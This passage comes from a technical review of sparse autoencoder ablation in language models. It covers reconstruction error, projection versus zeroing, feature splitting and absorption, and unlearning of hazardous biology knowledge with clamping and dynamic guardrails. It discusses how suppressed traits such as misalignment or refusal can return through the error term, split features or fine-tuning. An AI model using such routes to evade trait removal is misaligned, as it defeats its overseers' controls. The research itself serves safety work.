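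Reconstruction errors may lie along directions that matter to the model. Engels and colleagues cite an earlier finding that these errors raise the loss more than random changes of the same length. In follow-up work, that difference disappeared when the errors were compared with changes along the direction between two real activations instead of a random direction.

*Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes close to directly comparing dropping the error with keeping it. The experiment used CLIP, a model that can classify images by matching them to text descriptions, and amplified every active feature in its final image activation. On the Tiny-ImageNet test set, one version of CLIP classified 56.6% of images correctly without any edit. Accuracy fell to 39.5% when the features were amplified and the error was dropped. It rose to 58.1% when the change from amplifying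 the features was added to the original activation, which keeps the error.

Keeping the reconstruction error is therefore a natural default. *ESSI* (2026), which removes concepts from an image generator, subtracts only the change in the selected features. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) does much the same when it scales a visual feature and calls decoding the edited features directly "naive".

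### Why projection differs from zeroing

A projection acts on the whole activation, including the error:

h′ = (I − VVᵀ)(b + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ) + (I − VVᵀ) e

Projection removes any part of e that lies along V and leaves the rest. The model never runs on a reconstruction, so the drawback described above doesn't apply. Projection also corrects for an encoder that misses a feature on some tokens, as the encoder did on token B.

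A projection cannot make up for a direction that the dictionary lacks. If no feature points towards part of the concept, V cannot include that part, and it passes through with the rest of the error. So for a projection, the error matters mainly as a sign that the dictionary may be missing directions.

The FVU weights directions by their variance, so a low FVU is only weak evidence that the dictionary reconstructs any particular concept well. A dictionary could miss a concept that accounts for a thousandth of the variance and still have almost the same FVU as one that captured it.

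Kissane and colleagues tested how well two dictionaries, one trained on web text and one on chat data, captured the "refusal direction" in Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. This direction is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. On chat data, the web-text dictionary explained 75% of the variance and the chat dictionary 81%. The difference was much larger for refusal. It took more than 32 features from the web-text dictionary to approximate the refusal direction better than a single feature from the chat dictionary did.

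The missing direction also affected ablation. Kissane and colleagues took the feature in each dictionary closest to the refusal direction and projected that feature's direction out at every layer during inference. Removing the chat feature's direction suppressed refusals more than removing the web-text feature's, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself. The web-text feature seemed to represent references to harm in general. The researchers suspect that harmful instructions are so rare in web text that using one of the autoencoder's 32,768 features for them would have helped little. They describe the results as preliminary, and they tested only one small model and one autoencoder per dataset.

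### What the error consists of

The refusal example shows that a dictionary can lack a useful direction, but it doesn't show how much of the error consists of such directions. Engels and colleagues studied this with 329 autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They collected about 247,000 activations from general text, fitted linear regressions to 150,000 of them, and tested the regressions on the rest.

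One regression predicted the squared length of the error from the activation h. It explained 70–95% of the variance in that quantity, so the activation itself largely reveals how badly the autoencoder will do. Another predicted the error vector with a matrix B, splitting the error into two parts:

e = B h + u

The linear part, B h, accounted for 15–72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the autoencoder. Random mistakes would not be predictable this way. Engels and colleagues take this to mean that the autoencoders mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. They also found that shrinkage, in which the autoencoders rebuild activations in the right direction but too short, can't fully explain the result. The reconstructions were about 10% too short, but the linear part had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the activation.

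The remainder, u, is the nonlinear part. Engels and colleagues measured it as a share of the activation's total variance. In the middle layers they studied, this share stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew at a fixed L0. In other layers it seemed to fall somewhat with dictionary size, although they had few autoencoders to compare there. The share also fell when more features could be active on each token.

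The nonlinear part of the error appears harder to turn into features. Engels and colleagues chose a dictionary whose linear and nonlinear error parts were about the same size, then trained a new autoencoder on each part. The autoencoder for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. The gap is modest, so this doesn't show that the nonlinear part contains no learnable features.

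Both parts of the reconstruction error affect the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction at inference, the model recovered some of its lost performance, roughly in proportion to the part's size. But the experiments don't show which concepts the error contains, or whether a trait someone wants to remove is among them.

### Will larger dictionaries remove the error?

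Larger dictionaries do reduce the error, but the evidence suggests that size alone won't eliminate it. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the normalised squared error, which is close to the FVU, to their GPT-4 autoencoders. It has one term that shrinks as the dictionary grows and another that depends only on k, the number of active features:

error floor = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The error floor is about 0.20 with 32 active features and about 0.18 with 128. For a dictionary of 16 million features with 32 active, the full formula gives an error of about 0.30. If the formula holds beyond the sizes Gao and colleagues tested, two-thirds of that error would remain however large the dictionary became. They weren't sure why the floor exists, but suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise.

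The nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues found could account for some of this floor, but their extrapolation levels off above the nonlinear error, which implies that some linear error would remain too. They also found that larger dictionaries tend to reconstruct poorly the same tokens that smaller ones do. Searching for better feature strengths at inference, with the directions fixed, lowered the FVU by 3–5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. They concluded that there is room to improve autoencoders in ways other than making them larger.

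Later work has mostly tried to improve the dictionaries. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (*Resurrecting the Salmon*, 2025) trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 on only medical questions and answers. At similar sizes and sparsity, these explained 15–20% more of the variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope dictionaries. The remaining error was smaller and less linearly predictable, which suggests the specialised dictionaries had learned directions the general ones missed.

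The evidence from O'Neill and colleagues doesn't establish their stronger conclusion that specialised dictionaries of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires. The nonlinear part remained, and a linear regression can miss a concept that is present.

It takes less compute to keep the general dictionary and add to it. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) trains a second autoencoder on the first one's errors in a chosen domain, then adds the two reconstructions. This suits ablation because a concept that used to pass through in the error may get its own feature, which someone can then remove, while the original features stay the same.

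Fine-tuning an autoencoder can also make its reconstructions less harmful without finding better features. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) fine-tunes the autoencoder briefly so that the language model's predictions on the reconstruction match its original ones. This removed 20–50% of the extra loss caused by dropping the reconstruction error. Several fine-tuning methods gave similar gains, but the gains weren't additive when the methods were combined, which suggests that they all correct the same mistake. Results on other tests of dictionary quality were mixed, and the fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that the dictionary contains the concept someone wants to ablate.

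For removing one known concept, the text used to train the dictionary may matter more than the dictionary's size. This is an inference from measurements on models whose weights stayed fixed, and it doesn't establish whether lower reconstruction error leads to better interventions.

### Using the error to decide when to steer

The error can also serve as a warning. Chatzoudis and colleagues used it to decide, image by image, whether to steer CLIP at inference. Their method multiplies all active features by the same factor and adds the resulting change to the activation. Written in terms of the error, the steered activation is

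h′ = h + α(h − b) − αe

where α sets the strength and b is the decoder's bias, which is close to the average activation. (They then rescale h′ to the length of h.) The middle term exaggerates whatever makes the image unusual. The last term is a distortion, and its length is α‖e‖, so it grows with the image's own reconstruction error.

A single autoencoder was trained on three image collections, and the method was tested on nine. A gate switched steering off whenever an image's fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) exceeded a threshold. The threshold was set without labels, from the range of FVU values on two of the training collections. The table shows results for six of the test sets, with the threshold at the 99th percentile of those values.

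| Test set | Accuracy without steering | Always steered | Steered with the gate | Share of images steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photos) | 61.1% | 64.6% | 64.6% | 100% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 51.8% | 48.8% | 51.8% | 0.6% |
| Aircraft | 24.9% | 18.6% | 24.9% | 0.1% |
| SUN (scenes) | 51.8% | 45.8% | 51.9% | 7% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 78.5% | 79.7% | 78.8% | 24% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 31.6% | 30.8% | 31.6% | 86% |

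On birds, aircraft and scenes, the gate prevented nearly all the damage by hardly ever steering. The average fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was about 1.93 on the bird images, compared with about 0.21 on CIFAR-100. An FVU above 1 is worse than always guessing the average activation.

The other two rows show the limits of the gate. On Caltech101, steering helped overall, but the gate blocked it on most images and lost most of the benefit. On EuroSAT, steering did slight harm, but the FVU was low enough that the gate allowed it on most images. A stricter threshold reduced the share of images steered to 54%, yet accuracy fell to 30.4%, lower than with every image steered. The images with the lowest FVU must have included many that steering harmed.

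Low reconstruction error doesn't make every feature safe to amplify. Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest this is because the features that matter most for reconstructing an activation need not be the ones that matter for the task. FVU can still help identify images that the dictionary represents badly.

A gate like this would also suit optional steering better than the removal of harmful concepts. The model can safely go without an optional improvement on difficult inputs, but switching off concept removal where the error is high would leave the harmful concept untouched where the dictionary is least informative. During fine-tuning, the model could learn the trait from those examples. This is a prediction from how training works, since the experiments with CLIP never updated the model.

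### Does an unwanted concept get through?

Whether the error carries enough of a concept to matter depends partly on how strongly the model is pushed to use it. Under ordinary conditions, ablating features alone can be enough to disable a behavior. Marks and colleagues estimated how much each feature and error term contributed to subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. Ablating only a few features at inference eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with every error term left in place. The model couldn't use any information about the subject that remained in the errors well enough to compensate.

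*SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) stress-tested these interventions at inference time and found that suppressed behaviour could be recovered while the selected features stayed clamped, often with no measurable reactivation of those features. The model must have had other routes to the behaviour, which could include the reconstruction error as well as unclamped features. This is compatible with the Pythia-70M result, since a model may not rely on such routes in normal use but still be able to use them in a stress test.

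Fine-tuning is one source of such pressure because it can strengthen any route that lowers the loss. When someone zeroes a feature but keeps the reconstruction error, gradients still pass through the error, as the previous section implies. The model could then learn to use the concept through the error without activating the zeroed feature. The return of misalignment that Ustaomeroglu and Qu observed after prolonged training might have involved this route, although their evidence points to other features and layers.

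Another experiment by Marks and colleagues, which includes some training, had an encouraging result. They built a classifier on Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses, using training data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. On balanced test data, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and the profession only 61.9%. They then ablated the features that a human judge considered irrelevant to the task.

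| Classifier | Answers match profession | Answers match gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| After the ablation | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| After the ablation and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% |

Gender still predicted every training label, so retraining rewarded the classifier for using any gender information left after the ablation. But the share of its predictions that matched gender fell to 52.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance. If the reconstruction error contained information about gender, the classifier didn't learn to use it.

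However, this result comes from one small classifier, which could also fit the same data by using profession. This is the favourable case from the previous section, in which a partial block can steer learning towards the intended solution. The result doesn't show what would happen if the unwanted concept were the only way to lower the loss, or if training changed the language model enough that the error contained more of the concept.

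Dropping the reconstruction error during fine-tuning would close this route but probably create another problem. The later layers would adapt to reconstructed activations, then receive the original ones when the autoencoder was removed for deployment. Any part of the concept in the error would also return then, and training could neither have strengthened those layers' response to it nor weakened a response they already had. Projection avoids this mismatch because it does not replace the activations with reconstructions, so it is safer during training, provided that the dictionary contains the directions that need to be removed.

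## What happens when one concept is divided among several features?

A dictionary can contain every direction that makes up a concept and still have no single feature for the whole concept. Several features may each represent it in different contexts, so ablating one removes the concept in only some contexts.

Feature splitting and feature absorption can both divide a concept among several features. In splitting, a "mathematics" feature might be replaced by "algebra" and "geometry" features in a larger dictionary. In absorption, a general feature fails to activate on certain tokens, where a more specific feature represents its concept instead. Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature looks right in nearly every example a person reads.

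### Measuring splits and absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, measured both with a concept that is easy to check, a word's first letter. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few example words with their first letters, asked for the first letter of a new word, and recorded the activation on that word's token. They did all of this at inference.

They first trained a linear probe for each letter, a simple classifier that takes the whole activation as input. This tested whether the activation contained information about the first letter. No feature in the Gemma Scope dictionaries classified first letters as well as the probes did.

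To detect a split, they used k-sparse probes, which take as input the strengths of only the k most useful features. They scored each probe by F1, which combines the fraction of its positive predictions that are correct with the fraction of true cases it finds. If going from k to k + 1 features raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted the extra feature as part of a split. For the letter L in one dictionary, a second feature raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further feature added less than 0.01. One of the two features was active on words starting with a lowercase l, and the other on words starting with a capital L.

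To detect absorption, they looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which all k features were silent. They then estimated how much zeroing each active feature would lower the model's score for the correct letter relative to the other letters. A token counted as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect beat the runner-up by at least 1.0 and its direction had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe's. The result is

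absorption rate = absorbed tokens ÷ tokens the probe correctly assigns to the letter

In one layer-3 dictionary, a feature that seems to mean "starts with S" has an F1 of 0.81 but does not fire on the word "short". A feature for the word "short" fires instead. Its cosine with the "starts with S" probe is 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe direction. Zeroing the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's preference for S. That effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues removed the probe direction from the feature before ablating it.

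The measure probably undercounts absorption. It misses cases where two features share the absorbed concept or where the general feature fires weakly, and it stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has moved information about the letter to the position where it will answer. A later version in SAEBench, a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, avoids the layer limit by measuring each feature's contribution along the probe direction instead of the effect of ablating it (*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, 2025). *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from letters to families of concepts and requires the absorbing feature to supply at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe. Because papers measure absorption differently, their rates are not directly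 comparable.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including their own for small Llama and Qwen models. Absorption was more common in wider dictionaries, and both absorption and splits were more common at low L0. Wider dictionaries leave less reconstruction error, but they are also more likely to divide a concept among features.

Their editing experiment suggests that dividing a concept among several features makes it harder to edit. They zeroed the feature for a word's true first letter and switched on the feature for another letter. The edit worked better with dictionaries of 16,000 features than with dictionaries of 65,000. Even where it worked best on average, it completely changed the model's answer for some tokens and had no effect on others.

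### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Absorption follows from the training objective when one concept occurs only together with another. Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short", with both of length one and perpendicular. The activation is f₁ on most S-words and f₁ + f₂ on "short". Chanin and colleagues consider a dictionary with two features and a number δ between 0 and 1 that sets the amount of absorption:

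z₁ = (f₁ − δf₂)·h, with decoder direction d₁ = f₁

z₂ = f₂·h, with decoder direction d₂ = f₂ + δf₁

On an ordinary S-word, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the reconstruction is f₁, as it should be. On "short", z₁ is 1 − δ and z₂ is 1, which gives

ĥ = (1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁ = f₁ + f₂

The reconstruction is perfect for every value of δ. But the strengths on "short" add up to 2 − δ, so a penalty on their sum is lowest at δ = 1, where the "starts with S" feature doesn't fire on "short".

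This version of the proof lets d₂ grow longer than one. If training rescales every direction to length one, as it does for Gemma Scope, the sum on "short" becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls from 2 to about 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1. A penalty on the number of active features also favours full absorption, since one feature is then active instead of two. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same point about TopK autoencoders, where absorption frees one of the k places for a feature that can reduce the error elsewhere.

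Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism on artificial activations built from known directions. The autoencoder recovered all the directions when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only with another. Absorption was partial when the directions varied in strength. The general feature still fired on examples with both directions, but more weakly, at 0.22 instead of 1 in one case.

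Zeroing feature 1 leaves f₁ in place on "short", as happens with other tokens that an encoder misses. Projecting out d₁ does remove f₁, because d₁ still points in the right direction.

Real dictionaries divide concepts less neatly. The "short" feature has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe. If that is a fifth of the main "starts with S" feature's cosine, the main feature's cosine is about 0.6. Projecting out the main feature's direction would then remove only about 36% of the squared length of the probe's direction. The remaining 64% may overstate how much of the concept is left, since the direction that best classifies a concept need not be the one the model uses.

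### A worked example of a split

This example uses invented numbers to show how splitting a concept affects ablation and then training. Suppose feature 1 represents an unwanted concept in 70% of the contexts where the concept occurs, and feature 2 represents it in the other 30%. Each feature's activation is 1 in its own contexts and 0 in the other's. The decoder directions have length one and a cosine of 0.6, so we can write them as d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The table shows how much of the concept's squared length each ablation leaves.

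| Ablation | Contexts of feature 1 | Contexts of feature 2 | Average over all contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero feature 1 | 0% | 100% | 30% |
| Project out d₁ | 0% | 64% | 19% |
| Project out the best single direction | 5% | 42% | 16% |
| Project out d₁ and d₂ | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Zeroing feature 1 has no effect on the second group of contexts. Projecting out d₁ removes the 0.6² = 36% of d₂ that overlaps with it and leaves 64%. Projecting out even the best single direction leaves 16% on average, because the concept occupies two dimensions.

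At inference, the effect on behaviour may be smaller than the 64% suggests, because a later layer that reads the concept only along d₁ now receives nothing in either group. But during fine-tuning, the later layers can learn to read the remaining vertical part of d₂.

The earlier layers can adapt as well. If fine-tuning rewards the concept while feature 1 is zeroed, training strengthens the concept along d₂ wherever only feature 2 is active. The same weights process all contexts, so the model may start representing the concept along d₂ in the first group too. An ablation that covered 70% of the contexts at the start could then cover far fewer by the end. When the ablation is removed, the model has the concept in a form that zeroing feature 1 barely affected.

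Projecting out d₁ slows this down, but not by much. In the simplified calculation from the section on fine-tuning, when the unwanted concept is the only way to fit the data, a leakage of 0.64 means that learning along d₂ takes about 2.4 times as long and the concept ends up 1.6 times as strong as it would without the ablation. If an intended solution is also available, the concept's final strength falls only from 0.50τ to 0.45τ.

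No one has tested this exact case in a language model. The closest evidence is that misalignment returned under Ustaomeroglu and Qu's feature penalty, but the features that took over may not have been parts of a split concept.

### Ablating the whole family

The obvious remedy is to ablate every feature that carries the concept. With labelled examples, people can find these fairly easily by adding features to a sparse probe until its F1 stops improving. Without labels, they can look for features with similar decoder directions. Jin and colleagues do this during dictionary training, using each feature's nearest neighbour to find likely duplicates.

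Absorbing features are much harder to find by direction alone. Chanin and colleagues report that these features typically have a cosine of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe. In Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have about 2,300 dimensions, a random direction has more than a one in ten chance of exceeding their threshold of 0.025. If decoder directions were random, nearly 1,900 features in a dictionary of 16,000 would pass. Raising the threshold to 0.1 would exclude almost all chance matches but also many true absorbers. So the absorption measure also tests what each feature does on tokens where the main features are inactive. Applying this test to a trait such as deceptiveness requires a reliable way to tell which tokens carry the trait, which is much harder than checking a first letter.

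Adding absorbers to the ablated set also removes more unrelated information than adding the parts of a split, since each absorber encodes something else as well. Zeroing the "short" feature removes the word's meaning along with its first letter. In the absorption example, projecting out both d₁ and d₂ removes f₂ entirely, because together they span f₁ and f₂. Projecting out d₁ alone would have been enough to remove f₁.

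### Retraining after an incomplete removal

In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) studied what happens when people remove only the concepts they recognise as unwanted and then retrain the model. Their concept bottleneck models were image classifiers that first score an image for a list of concepts people can interpret, then predict the label from those scores. The study did not involve sparse autoencoders or language models.

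One of their datasets, Waterbirds, tests whether a classifier can tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most training photos show waterbirds against water and landbirds against land, so a model can do well by recognising the background. Six people flagged the concepts they considered spurious, and Enouen and Galhotra removed these from the models. The table shows the accuracy of two types of model on the combination of bird and background that each classified least accurately.

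| Version of the model | PIP-Net | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.9% | 25.8% |
| Flagged concepts removed | 74.4% | 13.9% |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| Removed, then retraining with CBDebug | 79.4% | 51.9% |

Removal alone helped PIP-Net slightly and made Post-hoc CBM worse. Enouen and Galhotra say removal can fail because the remaining concepts may partly encode the removed ones, or because the model may have relied so heavily on the removed ones that it has little else to use. They suspect heavy reliance was the problem for Post-hoc CBM, which had only 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 for PIP-Net.

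Ordinary retraining let the remaining concepts substitute for the removed ones. In Post-hoc CBM, other background concepts, such as "water" and "bamboo", rose to the top of the list. Because only the final layer was trained, the model had given more weight to remaining background concepts that it could already detect.

CBDebug, their own method, uses the flagged concepts to change the training data. It records how strongly each image activates them, then trains a second classifier to distinguish real pairings of these scores and labels from shuffled ones. It gives more weight to images whose background does not predict their label, and alters some of the other images by mixing in pictures of the flagged concepts. On Post-hoc CBM, the reweighting alone reached 55.6%, slightly more than the full method. Results for that model had a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points between sessions,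 so the exact figures matter less than the direction of the change.

The reweighting works because it makes background information less useful for predicting the label, even when the remaining concepts carry that information. A similar approach might help when fine-tuning a language model with an incomplete family of features. Even if the features miss too much of the concept to block it, they may be good enough to identify which training examples to reweight or drop. This would not help if every training example contained the unwanted trait.

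After Marks and colleagues ablated gender-related features and retrained their classifier, it did not return to using gender. Their human judge may have found a more complete set of features, but the two studies differ in too many ways to know.

### Dictionaries with less absorption

Some newer autoencoders discourage absorption while learning the dictionary. A Matryoshka autoencoder nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and requires each to reconstruct the activation by itself, so the general features in a small dictionary can't leave gaps for specific features that only the larger ones contain. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) penalises features whose decoder directions are too similar.

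C²R, Jin and colleagues' method, penalises similar features according to how they are used across a batch of tokens. For each pair of similar features, it takes the Euclidean length of each feature's list of activation strengths over the batch and adds the two lengths. Suppose a concept occurs with strength 1 on 100 tokens. If one feature carries the concept on all of them, the total is √100 = 10. If one feature carries it on 70 tokens and another on the remaining 30, the total is √70 + √30 ≈ 13.8. An ordinary penalty on the sum of strengths is 100 in both cases, so it does not discourage the split.

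Jin and colleagues compared five dictionary designs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with 65,536 features and an L0 of 100. They also ran two ablation tests from SAEBench at inference. One measures how well ablating features removes a spurious correlation, and the other measures how precisely changes to features target a chosen class. Higher scores are better on both.

| Design | Absorption rate | Removing a spurious correlation | Precision of the intervention |
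|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 26.8% | 0.048 | 0.004 |
| Batch TopK | 19.1% | 0.035 | 0.005 |
| OrtSAE | 8.2% | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| C²R | 6.6% | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% | 0.117 | 0.037 |

The three designs with the least absorption also did best on both ablation tests. This suggests that reducing absorption makes interventions more accurate, although the designs differ in other ways too. Matryoshka had the lowest absorption but reconstructed activations slightly less faithfully than the others. Absorption also varies by model. At layer 20, Batch TopK's rate was 14.7% in Llama-3-8B and 0.7% in Qwen3-8B.

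Another approach changes the training text instead of the autoencoder's design. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (*Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, April 2026) trained Matryoshka dictionaries with 30% of tokens replaced at random by "...", to break up words that often occur together. On a scale where 100 would mean no absorption, scores at an L0 of 20 rose from 86.1 to 88.5 for Pythia-160M and from 90.8 to 94.6 for Gemma-2-2B. The dictionaries explained slightly less of the variance.

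The benefit of masking faded as more features became active. For Gemma, the score fell slightly at an L0 of 80 and 160. Gains on the test of removing spurious correlations were uneven. Gemma's score fell from 22.8 to 21.2 at an L0 of 20 but rose from 23.0 to 30.1 at 40. Narayanaswamy and colleagues don't report the spread across repeated runs, so some of these differences may be noise.

*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also reports lower absorption than selected baselines on Gemma-2-2B. None of these studies used its dictionaries to ablate concepts while fine-tuning a language model, so any benefit for training is still a prediction.

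### When a split is harmless or useful

Chanin and colleagues do not treat every split as a fault. For example, separate features for uppercase and lowercase L are easy to recognise, and someone who wants to remove the whole concept can ablate both.

A split is useful when only part of a concept should be removed. If the concept in the 70/30 example is acceptable in the first group of contexts and harmful in the second, zeroing feature 2 removes it from the second group only, which would be impossible if a single feature covered both. Projecting out d₂ would be a poor choice here, because it would also remove 36% of the concept's squared length in the first group. Zeroing is therefore more selective at inference, but during fine-tuning the model could still learn the harmful behaviour through feature 1.

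Methods that discourage similar features could remove this option. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C²R may suppress distinct concepts whose directions are moderately aligned. For example, someone who wants to remove medical misinformation but keep medical knowledge needs a dictionary with separate features for the two, even if their directions are close.

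## What else is lost when a feature stands for more than one thing?

Besides splitting a concept across too many features, a dictionary can contain a single feature that covers too much, so ablating that feature removes things people wanted to keep. This collateral damage has three causes, and a better dictionary can fix only two of them.

### Three causes of collateral damage

A feature may misfire, meaning that the encoder activates it on inputs unrelated to the concept. If a feature for pathogens is also active on recipes, zeroing it changes how the model processes recipes.

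A feature's decoder direction may also overlap with a direction that the model uses for something else. Even if the feature fires only where it should, removing it still takes away part of that other information on those tokens, and projecting the direction out does so on every token.

Removing a feature can do damage even when the feature stands for only one concept, because the model may use that concept for both harmless and harmful answers. For example, a model may need the concept of natural selection to explain antibiotic resistance in hospitals and also to answer a question about making a pathogen more dangerous. Removing the feature for natural selection harms both answers.

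A better dictionary could fix misfiring and overlap, because it could contain a feature that doesn't fire on recipes and points only along the concept. No dictionary can fix shared use, because if the model needs a concept to explain antibiotic resistance, removing that concept harms the explanation. The remedies for shared use are to target a narrower concept or to remove the concept only in some contexts. The boundary between overlap and shared use is not perfectly sharp, because even a perfect removal does some damage when a direction worth keeping overlaps with the concept itself. Only overlap beyond that results from the dictionary.

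### Removing hazardous biology knowledge

Most of the evidence comes from unlearning, the attempt to remove knowledge from a trained model. The usual test is WMDP-bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful for biological weapons. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) used WMDP-bio to test feature ablation at inference on two small Gemma models.

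They chose features by comparing a "forget" collection of text about hazardous biology with a "retain" collection from Wikipedia. They counted how often each feature was active in each, discarded features active on more than a set share of the retain tokens (1%, for example), and kept those most often active on the forget text. This screens out features that are often active on general text, but it can't detect overlap between decoder directions because it doesn't examine them. General Wikipedia text is also a weak guide to which features the model needs for harmless biology.

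Zeroing the chosen features had little effect, so Farrell and colleagues set a feature's strength to a negative value, −m, whenever it was active:

h′ = h − (z + m) d

One of their features responded to text about evolution, natural selection and adaptation. They tested it on a question about why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. With the feature set to zero, the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99. With the feature clamped to about −20, it chose a wrong answer with similar confidence. Scores on unrelated subjects fell only when the clamp went beyond −30. This is a good example of shared use because the feature is fairly clean and clamping it removed knowledge of ordinary evolutionary biology.

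The formula also shows why misfires do more damage under clamping than under zeroing. On the hazardous text, this feature reached a strength of 10.88, so a clamp of −20 subtracts 30.88 times its direction, about three times as much as zeroing would. On a token where the feature misfires weakly, at 0.1, the clamp still subtracts 20.1 times the direction, which is 201 times as much as zeroing and about two-thirds of what the clamp subtracts on the hazardous text.

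Clamping several features at once removed about as much hazardous knowledge as Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a gradient-based method that fine-tunes the model to disrupt its activations on hazardous text. Clamping did more harm to answers in unrelated subjects but raised the next-token loss on web text less. The unrelated subjects included US history and geography, which hardly depend on biology, so shared use can't explain most of the harm. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either the autoencoders or the intervention method would have to improve before the approach could compete.

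They also tested whether the features' directions mattered by still using the encoder to determine when to intervene, but subtracting the directions of randomly chosen features. Unlearning became much weaker in Gemma-2-2b-it. It worked just as well in the older Gemma-2b-it, so in that model the encoder only had to detect when to intervene, and almost any large disturbance would do. Concept ablation by projection uses only the directions, so this kind of success is little evidence that the same features would work for it.

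### How SAEBench scores unlearning

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) turn the procedure into a standard test for dictionaries, also applied at inference. They try 16 settings for each dictionary, combining two limits on how often a feature may be active on the retain text, two feature counts (10 or 20), and four clamp strengths from 25 to 200. They discard every setting that reduces accuracy on four MMLU subjects below 99%. The dictionary's score depends on the lowest WMDP-bio accuracy among the remaining settings.

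Both accuracies count only questions that the original model answers correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options, which excludes most lucky guesses. For Gemma-2-2b-it, 522 of the 1,273 WMDP-bio questions pass this filter.

The limit on lost knowledge makes dictionaries comparable, because without it any of them could erase hazardous knowledge by wrecking the model. But of the four MMLU subjects, which are US history, geography, computer science and human aging, only human aging is close to biology, so a dictionary could score well by removing most of the model's knowledge of biology. The test measures misfiring and overlap much better than shared use.

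The unlearning score also depends on which layer the dictionary comes from. In two Gemma 2 models, Karvonen and colleagues found that dictionaries from the latest layers they tested scored near zero at every size, while those from earlier layers did better. They also point out that steering a few key features can change behaviour even when many features carry the concept. A good unlearning score therefore doesn't show that the chosen features contain the whole concept, which ablation during fine-tuning requires.

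### Acting only in the right context

Two replies to the 2024 result kept the idea of clamping but restricted when it happens. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, look at the whole text before deciding. They compute

ρ = tokens on which any chosen feature is active ÷ all tokens in the text

and clamp only if ρ exceeds a threshold, usually its 95th percentile on the retain text. When it does, they set all the chosen features to a large negative value on every token. They call the method dynamic guardrails.

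The table shows the percentage of questions the model still answered correctly after each method was applied, on the hazardous biology test and its cybersecurity counterpart. Guessing would score 25%. Each figure comes from the setting that removed the most knowledge while keeping at least 99% of the model's MMLU accuracy on unrelated subjects.

| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% |
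| RMU (changes the weights) | 50.0% | 88.0% |
| Static clamping (at inference) | 59.2% | 52.7% |
| Dynamic guardrails (at inference) | 29.6% | 26.7% |

Under the same limit on lost knowledge, the guardrails brought both scores close to chance. Static clamping had already beaten RMU on cybersecurity, so the 2024 finding that it did worse doesn't hold for every subject. Part of the gain came from ranking features by their average squared strength instead of how often they were active. This change by Muhamed and colleagues lowered biology accuracy by 8% on average, even with static clamping. Strong static clamping with those features still reduced MMLU accuracy, but the gate largely prevented that.

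To see why the gate helps, suppose the chosen features are active on 1% of tokens in ordinary text and 30% in hazardous text, independently from token to token. Static clamping would then alter at least one token in 63% of ordinary 100-token passages. A gate that opens when ρ exceeds 5% would open on about one ordinary passage in 2,000 and on almost every hazardous one. Real misfires cluster, so the true difference is smaller. The gate is also less reliable on short texts. In a 10-token prompt, one misfire puts ρ at 10%, so the gate would open on nearly a tenth of ordinary prompts of that length.

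Muhamed and colleagues prove that gating reduces interventions on wanted text without missing any hazardous text, provided that all hazardous text on which the features fire reaches the threshold. Otherwise, a stricter gate protects more wanted text but lets more hazardous text through.

The gate leaves the features unchanged but confines the effects of misfiring and overlap to the texts it flags, where the damage may be severe. Shared use is harder to avoid, since a harmless question about viruses may activate the same features as a hazardous one.

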